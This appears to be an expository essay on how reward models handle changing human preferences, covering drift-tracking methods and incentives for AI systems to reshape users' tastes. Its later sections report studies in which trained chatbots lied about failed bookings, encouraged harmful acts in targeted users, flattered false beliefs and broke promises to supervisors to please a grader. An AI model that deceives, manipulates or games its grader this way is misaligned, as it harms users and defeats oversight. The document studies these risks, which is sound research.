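A fixed function could fit every pick Stanley made on the way to his car by giving alien faces a high value until wheels appear, and cars a high value from then on. But it only describes the switch after the fact. Such a function exists for any record of choices. Let r(h, a) be 1 if the person picked item a after seeing the history h, and 0 otherwise. Within a session, the full history gets longer with every round, so the same history never comes up twice. The function therefore never contradicts itself, but it doesn't help predict the next pick.

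Carroll and colleagues prove something similar for sequential decisions. Even when a person's reward function changes, the problem can be turned into an ordinary one with a single fixed reward, whatever rule is used to score whole histories. Their construction includes the entire history in the description of the current state and gives no reward until the end, when the reward is the history's score. So finding a fixed reward that fits a person's behaviour is no evidence that their preferences were stable.

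The boredom formula avoids this problem because it allows only three numbers per item, and those numbers have to fit every round. In the example, it predicts that picture A will be worth 10 again after a long break. If A is still worth only 6 after a month away, the formula is wrong, and a real change in taste becomes a serious possibility. Stigler and Becker also make predictions that could fail. They expect a tax to reduce addicts' use of a good only slightly if the good is like heroin, but much more if it is like music.

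They say that their general thesis can't be proved directly, and even call it "trivial", because it merely amounts to advice to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. That is a sensible way to start, but each fixed-preference model still has to be tested on whether it predicts new choices better than an equally simple model in which tastes change.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler models can't rule out some absurd explanations of behaviour, including that people act to frustrate their own preferences. We can't tell from choices alone which parts of behaviour come from preference and which from error.

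### Whose judgment the function uses

Another way to keep the reward function fixed is to make the person's current state one of its inputs. The reward is then R(x, a, θ), where θ is the person's cognitive state, defined broadly enough to include their tastes. When the person changes, θ changes but R stays the same, so the model is formally stationary.

Carroll and colleagues show what this leaves unsettled with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, Diana rates the nudge −100. If it gets her moving, she feels energised, rates it +100, and says she would want it even when she is tired. R contains both ratings but doesn't specify which one the trainer should act on. One possible rule is to score each nudge by how she feels at the time, but somebody still has to choose that rule, because adding θ to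 the model doesn't determine it.

Someone who thinks preferences are discovered might answer that one of the two Dianas is closer to what she really wants. Carroll and colleagues doubt that engineers could find out which one. The engineers would need either a correct account of how people's feedback departs from their true preferences, or a way to put people in a state where they express those preferences directly. The usual account is the Bradley-Terry model, which Carroll and colleagues call clearly wrong as a description of people. Some philosophers have thought that reaching such a state would require knowing everything.

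### Refitting after the person has changed

Refitting works best when people's preferences change for their own reasons, as the birdwatcher's did. New comparisons will reflect the change, and a reward model refitted to those comparisons will serve these people better than the old one.

Refitting the model on new comparisons doesn't correct for induced change, as in the case of the user who came to like glossy symmetrical faces. The new comparisons favour glossy faces, so the refitted model scores them highly and the next version of the program produces more of them. The model also does very well on held-back comparisons, because the user really does prefer such faces now. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about reward lock-in, in which a system holds someone to the preferences they had when it learned the reward. They say that by the time of the refit, the person may ask for things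 to stay as they are. New comparisons from the same user can't reveal what they would have liked without the program.

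## The case for tracking preferences as they change

Refitting a reward model on a schedule is a rough way to deal with preference drift. The scores go out of date between refits, and at each refit engineers have to decide what to do with the old comparisons. Researchers who favour tracking treat both as estimation problems. They try to detect a change in preferences early, give less weight to judgments from before it, and keep the choices on offer varied enough to reveal a new preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a 2026 paper that supports this approach, says the key challenge is distinguishing stable signal from transient noise.

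### Detecting drift during a search

Engineers working on interactive optimisation faced this problem before developers of language models did. In interactive optimisation, a program searches for a good design and consults a person along the way, because the objectives conflict and only the person knows how to trade them off. A house buyer, for example, might want both a low price and a short journey to work. *A Reactive Search Optimization approach to interactive decision making* (Campigotto, 2010) uses "preference drift" to mean a person's tendency to change their preferences during such a search. People may revise their priorities without noticing as they see more solutions, so the program can't rely on them to report the change.

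With Andrea Passerini and Roberto Battiti, Campigotto added drift handling to an existing algorithm called BC-EMO, short for Brain-Computer Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization. Despite the name, the person only has to rank designs. The extended algorithm works like this:

1. The program breeds designs for 200 generations without consulting anyone, to find a range of good trade-offs.
2. It shows the person five or ten designs to rank, and does so again every 100 generations. From the rankings it learns a model of the person's preferences, which then guides the breeding.
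3. Before learning from a new ranking, it checks how well the current model predicts that ranking, and compares the result with the model's accuracy on the previous batch.
4. If accuracy has fallen by more than 10 percentage points, the program assumes that the person's preferences have changed. It multiplies the weight of every older example by 1 − x, where x is the fall in accuracy. A fall from 90% to 60% gives x = 0.3, so older examples keep 70% of their weight. If the fall is 50 points or more, they lose all of it.
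5. It also replaces the current designs with random ones, so that the search can leave the region that suited the old preferences.
6. It fits a new model. If that model's accuracy is below 50%, the program discards it along with all the older examples, and searches without a preference model until the next ranking.

Campigotto tested this on a standard mathematical problem with two objectives, whose best trade-offs lie in several separate regions. Five formulas simulated the person's preferences in turn, changing every 300 generations and gradually shifting the emphasis towards the first objective. The error was how far the program's solution fell short of the one it would have found if given the current formula.

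The original BC-EMO kept every example at full weight, and its error exceeded 35% after the last switch. A version that learned only from the latest batch had an error of more than 30% between generations 900 and 1200, but recovered fully soon after generation 1400. With drift detection and ten designs per ranking, the error mostly stayed within 10%, apart from a spike at generation 900. After the last switch, this version needed only two rankings to bring its error within 1%.

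Only the version with drift detection restarted its designs from scratch, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of reweighting from the benefit of restarting. The restart may have mattered a great deal, because Campigotto attributes the original algorithm's failure to designs that stayed trapped near the best solutions for the first two formulas.

### How much of the past to keep

A person may also stop caring about one objective and start caring about another. A project manager might worry about cost at first and about the finishing date as the deadline gets closer. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, extended BC-EMO to identify which objectives still matter to the person. Each time the person ranks five designs, the program finds the objectives that best explain the order. If these include one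 that the search is ignoring, the program treats the person's preferences as having changed and discards the earlier rankings.

Their simulated person cared about two of up to 20 objectives and changed preferences once, at the third of nine rankings. The researchers varied the size of the change from nothing to a complete swap between relevant and irrelevant objectives. They compared their method, which resets after detecting a change, with keeping all the rankings and with keeping only the latest one. Their method gave the best final solutions, and keeping only the latest ranking gave the worst at every size of change. When nothing had changed, however, keeping all the rankings gave better results during the search, probably because it is easy to detect a change that hasn't happened from a ranking of only five designs.

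Campigotto reports that discarding old examples worked better than discounting them by a fixed factor, whereas Shavarani and colleagues got poor results from keeping only the latest ranking. Old judgments are more useful when preferences change rarely, and the simulated person's preferences changed only once in nine rankings in Shavarani and colleagues' study, compared with every three rankings in Campigotto's.

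Suppose somebody compares the same two pictures 100 times, picking A over B in 80% of the first 50 comparisons and 20% of the next 50. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the true gap was ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39 at first and −1.39 afterwards. Pooling all 100 comparisons gives 50% and a gap of 0, which matches neither half.

Now suppose the newest comparison has weight 1, the one before it 0.95, the one before that 0.95², and so on. If the picks are spread evenly within each half, the weighted share for A is about 24% and the gap is about −1.14. This is much closer to the person's current preference, but the estimate rests on less evidence. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw² for weights w, is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision, which here is about 39.

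| Weighting | Estimated chance of picking A | Estimated reward gap, A minus B | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 equally | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 0.99 per step back | 43% | −0.30 | 92 |
| 0.95 per step back | 24% | −1.14 | 39 |
| 0.80 per step back | 20% | −1.39 | 9 |
| Last 50 only | 20% | −1.39 | 50 |

A discount factor of 0.80 removes nearly all of the old preference, but it leaves the equivalent of only nine comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Using only the last 50 comparisons is better than any of the discounts, because it removes the old preference completely and still leaves 50 to learn from. Engineers can do this only if they know when the change happened, so it is worth trying to detect it. Discounting makes more sense for a gradual change, which has no single date. If the preference never changed, a factor of 0.95 wastes about three-fifths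 of the data.

### Discounting in language models

Son and colleagues applied the same weighting to language models in 2024. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (DPO), multiplies each comparison's penalty by γ^(T − t − 1), where t is the time of the judgment, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. They divided their data into 100 time steps and used a γ of 0.95 in several tests, so a judgment from 50 steps before the newest kept about 8% of its weight.

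All of the drift was simulated. In one test, a reward model labelled the comparisons up to a certain date, and a different reward model labelled the later ones. When most labels had flipped shortly before the present, the weighted method beat the unweighted ones by as much as 20 percentage points in predicting current preferences. Another test used real survey answers, shifting gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The weighted method scored above 60%, against about 55% for the others. Adding the date to the prompt made little difference. Without drift, the weighted method did as well as ordinary DPO.

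The choice of γ is a weakness. In a third set of tests, where preferences changed abruptly, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which an engineer with real data wouldn't know. Their theory also assumes a known limit on the total drift. Even then, the guarantee is weaker than that of standard methods, which assume fixed preferences. The bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons rather than the square root, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

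Discounting by age also discards judgments that are still valid. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants long ones probably still wants accurate ones. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a program designed to forget only what is out of date. The program chooses one of four answers for a user, receives a rating for only that answer, and updates a small network that predicts ratings. It also tracks how much evidence it has about different features of users and answers. When a prediction is worse than usual for that user, the program lowers its confidence about the features involved, which makes it more likely to try answers with those features. Its confidence about the other features stays the same.

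They tested it on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models, and simulated drift by inverting some users' real ratings. With half the users' ratings inverted, selective forgetting achieved an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.601 for a program that always chose the answer with the highest predicted rating, 0.560 for one that used only a sliding window of recent ratings, and 0.542 for random choice. With stable preferences, selective forgetting gave no benefit (0.681 against 0.684).

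With three-quarters of the users' ratings inverted, a model that never updated scored 0.480, worse than choosing at random. This is good evidence against leaving a reward model unchanged after a drastic change in preferences. It is weaker evidence for selective forgetting, because inverting a user's ratings reverses everything they liked, including accuracy. The test doesn't include the case that motivates the method, a person who changes their mind about length but not about accuracy.

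A program can learn about a new preference only if it offers something that the person now prefers. *PREFER* (2026), which describes a system for summarising product reviews, includes a test in which a simulated user's interest moves gradually from one aspect of a product to another. The system's estimates lagged behind this change. They recovered better when the system chose its evidence partly at random, which suggests that randomness can stop it from settling too early on the user's earlier preference. Campigotto's random restart has the same purpose.

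### Learning from recent examples

Newer methods try to adapt without retraining a whole reward model. Sun and colleagues put a person's past comparisons into the input of a model already trained on other people's comparisons, which they call in-context reward adaptation. Engineers could follow a change in the person's preferences by replacing old comparisons with new ones. As with any other window, they would still have to decide how far back the comparisons should go.

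Sun and colleagues tested their method on 42 real people choosing between pairs of food lotteries. With 16 examples from people outside the training group, accuracy was about 63% from choices alone and about 71% when the examples included response times. These results show that the model can adapt to a new person, but not that it can follow one person through a change. Following a change is harder in one respect, because the examples may mix choices from before and after it. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) also infers a reward from a few past comparisons, but uses them to update a small set of weights specific to the user.

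An assistant can also store preferences in words. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) give an AI agent a written memory for each user. If the memory contains nothing relevant, the agent asks before acting. If it acts on an outdated preference, the user corrects it and it revises the memory. The agent needs these corrections as well as its questions, because if its memory says that the user likes Coke best, it has no reason to ask whether they now prefer Sprite.

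Liang and colleagues prove that if a user's preferences switch K times and the agent never learns from corrections, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. They also prove that the agent makes at most K mistakes if the first mistake after each switch leads to a correct update and the tasks are otherwise unambiguous. The proof depends on users noticing mistakes and explaining what they want. The experiments, in household tasks and online shopping, used simulated users whose personas were deliberately changed.

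Users often give corrections without being asked. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a language model on these follow-up messages. Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question with a full sentence and the user complains. The program calculates how likely each word of the answer would have been if the model had seen the complaint first, then trains the model towards those probabilities. Training on 14,000 real conversations improved most general test scores, but the researchers tested adaptation to individuals with simulated users.

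Zhang (2025), in *ARF-RLHF*, estimates satisfaction from the tone of users' replies and keeps updating the model that assigns rewards. To simulate drift, Zhang switched datasets every 500 training steps, from general instructions to mathematics, then common-sense questions, then conversation. This changes the task as well as the preference, so it only loosely resembles a person coming to value the same answer differently.

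In all of these drift tests, the researchers created the change themselves. They can therefore measure exactly how quickly a method recovers, but not how often or how much real preferences change. Measuring that would require people to judge the same items twice, and such data are scarce. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents another method for learning individual rewards, assumes that preferences stay fixed while the model adapts, and notes that existing benchmarks mainly offer static snapshots of users.

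Simulated changes are also cleaner than real ones are likely to be. The bored viewer, for example, alternates between pictures A and B while their underlying taste stays the same. Any discount factor below 1 gives the most recent pick the most weight, so the model always predicts that the viewer will repeat their last choice, and it is wrong every time. A method that tracks preferences still needs some account of why choices change.

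### Drift that the system causes

Like refitting, tracking follows a change in preference even if the program caused it. In the example with 100 comparisons, the weighted gap would be −1.14 whether or not the program had caused the person to prefer B.

Drift detectors may miss changes in taste that the system itself causes. BC-EMO reacts to a fall in accuracy, and the selective-forgetting program reacts to unusually bad predictions. If a person gradually comes to like what the system already expects them to like, its predictions get better, and neither detects the change.

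Campigotto wanted to track drift because people revise their priorities when a program shows them what is possible. A program that ignored every change it caused would therefore be much less useful. But engineers can't tell from the rankings alone whether someone has learned about better options or been worn down by the program.

A system that tracks preferences perfectly may even be rewarded for changing them. Suppose an image generator can score 6 out of 10 by serving someone's present taste, but would score 9 if that person came to like glossy faces, which it makes well. After the change, an accurate tracker would correctly give it a 9. Son and colleagues train their model on comparisons that people have already made, so it cannot influence those people during training. But if engineers train the generator to maximise its total score over many rounds with the same person, tracking can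 give it an incentive to change that person's taste.

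## The case that systems can gain by changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues work out mathematically when a system can score higher by changing someone's taste, as the image generator could with glossy faces. In their account, this depends largely on which of the person's preferences are used to score each moment, and on how far into the future those scores are added up.

### A decision process in which the person can change

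Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, s, and the system takes an action, a. The system then receives a reward, R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state, s′, with some probability. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon, H.

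This leaves out the possibility that the person whose judgments set the reward will change. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a dynamic-reward decision process, or DR-MDP, which also keeps track of the person's cognitive state, θ. Every θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the rule for what happens next covers the person as well as the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

This is the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. An action can therefore change how the person will judge later actions. An ordinary decision process is the special case where θ has only one possible value.

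Their main example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it does, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, or stays one. If it does nothing, he keeps his original views or returns to them. His rating of each action depends on the views he holds:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

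Bob originally wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he someday becomes a conspiracy theorist, but if he does become one, he wants it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if, as here, no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. We can't tell from the numbers which Bob is right, because they are the same in the example of Diana and her AI personal trainer, where many people would be more sympathetic to the influence.

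### Scoring by current preferences

Suppose engineers score each action by the views Bob holds at the time. The total is called real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ), summed over steps t = 0 to H − 1.

The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob judges it by his original views. Each later one scores 100, because by then he judges as a conspiracy theorist. Over H steps, showing conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing scores 10H. Influencing Bob therefore scores lower than doing nothing over two steps (0 against 20), but higher over three (100 against 30) and ten (800 against 100).

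By Bob's original views, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −300. But real-time reward is based on those views only for the first step, because he no longer holds them after that.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to using this objective. They typically maximise engagement, such as clicks, over a series of recommendations. Each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, and it counts the same whether or not the system has changed the user's preferences.

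### Scoring by initial preferences

An alternative objective, called initial reward, scores every step by the preferences Bob had at the start, R_θ₀, so his later approval does not add to the system's reward. This matches one way of using reward modelling, in which engineers learn a person's reward function once and then train a system against it over long interactions. If Bob starts with his original views, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing.

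But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers learn his rewards, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories indefinitely, which is called reward lock-in. Even if he loses interest, conspiracy theories still earn the most points by his starting views, and showing them turns him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it were trained on those initial preferences, it would probably keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

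An assistant trained on initial reward can also push someone away from their starting preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and rates his life at −10 per step. An assistant trained on initial reward would still encourage him to write, because it scores his life as a poet by his original ambition. Real-time reward does better here, because the best policy under it is to leave Derek alone.

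So both objectives can create an influence incentive. This means that every policy that best meets the objective makes the person's preferences different from what they would have been if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues also find drawbacks in six other objectives.

### Longer and shorter horizons

With real-time reward and a horizon of one or two steps, a system doesn't gain by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. That seems to favour short horizons, and Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about the danger of long ones for cases with two possible reward functions, no randomness, and a change of preference that the person can't reverse. If some policy earns a higher average real-time reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it, then for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person's preferences.

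The proof works because changing the person causes a one-time loss of reward but a gain at every later step. If the change loses 1,000 points and raises reward by 0.01 points a step, the system makes up the loss after 100,000 further steps. The theorem doesn't specify how long a horizon has to be in practice, and it counts distant rewards at full value. Many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards, so a small gain per step may never make up for a large loss. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, because he returns to his original views when the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar.

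Clickbait shows how a short planning horizon can be worse than a long one. It attracts more engagement than ordinary news at first, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, and they engage less afterwards. A system that optimizes only for the next click therefore always recommends clickbait, while one that plans further ahead recommends news because it counts the later losses. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.

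Lengthening a system's horizon may remove the incentive for one kind of influence and create an incentive for another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose engineers lengthen its horizon to discourage clickbait. The system then learns that getting users addicted yields even more reward. A very short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, including useful kinds such as teaching someone a difficult concept.

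Even for a single kind of influence, lengthening the system's planning horizon can first create an incentive to influence the person and then remove it. In one of the paper's constructed cases, the system must commit at the start to either influencing the person or doing nothing. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two rounds, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less each round after that. Doing nothing earns 1 point a round. Influence scores higher overall for horizons of six to 15 rounds, but not for shorter or longer ones. Something similar could happen with a new taste that wears off.

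### A generator that gains from a new taste

The same calculation works for image selection. In this invented example, a generator makes glossy faces well and abstract patterns badly, and its user likes abstract patterns. The generator earns a point whenever the user saves an image. Abstract patterns earn an average of 0.4 points a round. Glossy faces earn 0.1 at first, but after three rounds the user comes to like them, and the generator then earns 0.9 a round.

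| Horizon (rounds) | Serve the current taste | Change the taste, then serve the new one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 15.6 |

Changing the user's taste pays from a horizon of five rounds. That is well within a normal session of interactive evolution.

The result depends on users staying through the three poor rounds. Suppose a fifth of the remaining users leave after each of those rounds, and nobody leaves otherwise. Only 51% of users then reach the fourth round, and the generator's expected score over five rounds is 1.17 points if it changes their taste and 2.0 if it serves it. Changing their taste doesn't become the better strategy until the horizon reaches 19 rounds. A system whose users can easily leave therefore has less to gain from a slow and unpleasant change than from one that users enjoy throughout.

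Scoring every round by the user's original taste would remove this gain, because glossy faces would still score low. But the generator would then keep showing abstract patterns to a user who had grown tired of them for reasons of their own.

### Incentives and side effects

Picbreeder has no incentive to change its users' tastes. Its mutations are random, so they don't depend on how the user is likely to react, and the program isn't designed to maximise the number of images the user picks over a session. If people's tastes couldn't be changed, Picbreeder would breed images exactly as before, but the best policy for the glossy-face generator would change, because the three poor rounds would no longer lead to more picks later.

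Picbreeder's images may still change a user's taste as a side effect, for example if the user keeps breeding glossy faces from one early pick. Images that made the user like similar images more might also leave more descendants, but the program doesn't search for such images.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately define influence incentives broadly enough to include some side effects. In their example, a system's only objective is to act as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change people's preferences, then every policy that best meets the objective changes them, so the definition counts this as an incentive. Under an earlier definition by Everitt and colleagues, a system has an incentive only if being able to set the person's preferences directly would help it do better on its objective. The random system has no such incentive. The broad definition is useful for preventing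 harm whatever its cause, but the narrow one is more useful for predicting whether further training will push a system towards changing people. The narrow definition also distinguishes Picbreeder from the glossy-face generator.

An incentive in the narrow sense could arise if engineers replaced random mutation with a trained network and rewarded the network for the total number of images a user saved. A long series of interactions wouldn't create this incentive by itself. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained one language model over 1,500 interactions with a simulated user, introducing a new preference every 500, but their method learns from each reply separately rather than from a total score over the series.

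Engineers can also create a long horizon without intending to. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommender in 2016, which chose each video according to how long it expected the user to keep watching during the whole session. A similar image program would work like this:

1. A model predicts, for each possible menu, how many images the user will save in the rest of the session.
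2. The program shows the menu with the highest prediction.
3. Engineers retrain the model on the sessions that result, and the process repeats.

The program makes one choice at a time, but it predicts a quantity that includes later rounds. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session.

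In the glossy-face example, the model would learn the strategy from the last step to the first. Some users would already have seen two menus of glossy faces by chance, and in their data a third menu would lead to many more saved images. After retraining, the program would show such users a third menu, which would make a second menu worthwhile for users who had seen one. After another retraining, the first menu would look worthwhile too. This process requires enough chance exposure to glossy faces early on, and predictions precise enough to distinguish 2.1 from 2.0. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that accurate predictions are probably difficult in practice and that real users and platforms keep changing.

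### Objections to the model

One objection is that comparing a system with one that does nothing makes sense for a personal trainer, which can stay silent, but is harder to apply to an image generator, which has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. They reply that the comparison is still useful for theory, that other researchers have approximated it in practice, and that designers should be especially cautious where "doing nothing" is hard to define.

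The appeal to caution is less convincing, because without a baseline engineers may not know which changes to be cautious about. But the glossy-face calculation compares two policies that both show images, so it doesn't need a system that does nothing as a baseline. The policy that changes the user's taste scores higher.

Critics can also say that the examples are too simple. Bob has only two possible sets of views, and the system knows exactly how to move him from one to the other. Carroll and colleagues reply that a simple example is enough to prove that an objective can fail, though they agree that researchers need to study realistic settings with data from real people. They also argue that assuming perfect knowledge of how people change strengthens their conclusion, because even then there is no straightforward way to decide what the system should optimise.

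That is a good reply about the choice of objective, but it doesn't help predict what real systems will do, because a real system has to learn how people's tastes change. If it never shows someone three rounds of glossy faces, it can't learn that doing so leads to higher reward.

One could also object that if Bob's ratings are accurate, perhaps the system should turn him into a conspiracy theorist, since he will be much more satisfied overall. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes 100 points mean the same to Bob before and after the change. If Bob could foresee the result, he might rate the first conspiracy theory at −10,000 to prevent the change. As a conspiracy theorist, he could raise his own ratings in response, and this escalation would have no natural end.

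They also give an example that counts more directly against real-time reward. A person starts in a cognitive state in which they rate the system doing nothing at 5 points and influencing them at 0. Influence moves them to a second state, in which those ratings rise to 25 and 20. In both states, they prefer the system to do nothing. Over two steps, doing nothing twice earns 10 points, while influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 25. Real-time reward therefore favours a change that the person doesn't want before or after it happens, only because they rate everything higher afterwards.

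### What trained systems have done

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn harmful ways of pleasing users. They trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each cycle, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and training then reinforced the conversations they rated highly and discouraged those they rated badly. The updated chatbot was used in the next cycle.

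Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave lower ratings when it mentioned one. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or become violent. When only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, it learned to identify those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, didn't detect the difference.

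Williams and colleagues tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking rather than lie to them.

Most of this behaviour wins approval without changing what people want. The users in the therapy conversations already wanted drugs, and those who asked political questions already held the opinions that the chatbot learned to praise. One test comes closer to Bob's case. Its users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and if they went ahead, they enjoyed it and gave the chatbot higher ratings later in the conversation. Because this led to better ratings, the chatbot learned to change users' decisions by leaving out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, however.

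If long horizons encourage influence, training over more steps should have made the behaviour worse. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is only weak evidence about the theory. It suggests that the training methods of 2024 were not good at finding long strategies, even when these might have earned more reward.

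Their study had no real users, but they cite work from the same year by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing real people that wrong answers are right. This persuasion changes what people believe about an answer, which may or may not affect their taste.

Later work explains sycophancy without any change in the person. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct them. They proved that training increases agreement when agreeing answers are overrepresented among those to which the reward model gives high scores. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores g points more than every correction, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by

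e^(βg),

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the original model agrees 30% of the time and g is 1, agreement rises to 54% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 2. If the original model never agrees, training has nothing to amplify.

If annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns from their comparisons to score agreement highly. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that this bias in the scores was common and changed behaviour in every configuration they examined. They also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a deterioration in a model's behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

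Sycophancy alone is weak evidence that systems have learned to change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues present it as an example of undesirable influence that fits their model, but Shapira and colleagues explain it with only a fixed reward function and a single answer.

It is also hard to tell whether a model pursues high scores or does what its developers want, because both usually lead to the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these motives by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

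They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set claimed that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished by any means. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish.

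| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style across 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their behaviour changed much less when two of these other sources conflicted with each other, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority described in the documents.

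This experiment is stronger evidence than sycophancy that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue approval for its own sake, because it changed only the model's beliefs about who wanted what. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that training on the documents affected the models in other ways. The models also couldn't change what the grader rewarded, so they learned to satisfy its existing preferences. The glossy-face generator would have to learn that it could score higher by changing its user's preferences.

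## Does taste itself change while people select?

Stanley may have preferred cars to alien faces all along. No menu had offered him anything like a car until he saw the wheels, so his switch shows that his goal changed but not whether his taste did. Detecting a change in taste requires the same person to judge the same items more than once.

### What would count as a reversal

A user may pick picture A over picture B early in a session, and B over A later, without any change in taste. Someone with a steady 70% chance of picking A will give different answers on two occasions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). To show that taste has changed, a researcher has to find that the same person reverses choices more often after a long interval than after a short one.

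*Individual true and error model getting the most out of limited data* (2020) describes a design that psychologists who study decisions use to separate changes in preference from errors. They ask each question twice within a block, usually with other questions in between and perhaps with the options in reverse order. They assume that a person's true preferences may change between blocks but not within one, so if someone gives two different answers to a question within a block, one of them must be an error.

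Let e be the chance that an answer departs from the person's true preference. Two answers in the same block disagree when exactly one is an error, which has a probability of 2e(1 − e). If the true preference reverses between blocks with probability c, two answers from different blocks disagree with probability

D = (1 − c) × 2e(1 − e) + c × [1 − 2e(1 − e)].

With an error rate of 10%, two answers to the same question within a block disagree 18% of the time. Answers from different blocks also disagree 18% of the time if no preferences reverse between blocks, but about 31% of the time if a fifth of them do.

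A person's choices also show a change in taste only if the person is answering the same question each time. A user who picks a picture to breed from is partly judging what it might lead to, and that judgment depends on their goal and on what they know about the program. In Earle and colleagues' rebuilt Picbreeder, exact copies of the parents reappear on the next menu, but a selector who passes over one of them hasn't necessarily changed their taste, since a new picture may be better. A selector reverses a preference only if they choose a picture they had rejected over the one they had preferred to it.

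### How consistent people are about beauty

*The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023) measured how much people's ratings vary within one sitting. In one experiment, 50 people used a slider to rate the beauty of 75 varied photographs from 1 to 7, then rated them all again. The standard deviation of the difference between a person's two ratings was about 0.9 points, although ratings didn't rise or fall on average. If these differences are independent, normally distributed noise, then someone who likes one picture a full point more than another will still order the pair differently in the two sets of ratings about 23% of the time. When a user likes pictures about equally, a researcher will often mistake this noise for a change of taste.

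Memory can have the opposite effect, because people who recall their first rating may repeat it. Pombo and colleagues estimated this effect by giving every photograph a person's name and later asking people to rate it from the name alone. Removing the estimated effect of memory raised the standard deviation only from 0.91 to about 1.00 with 75 photographs, but from 0.24 to 0.52 with a single photograph. A retest therefore needs many pictures.

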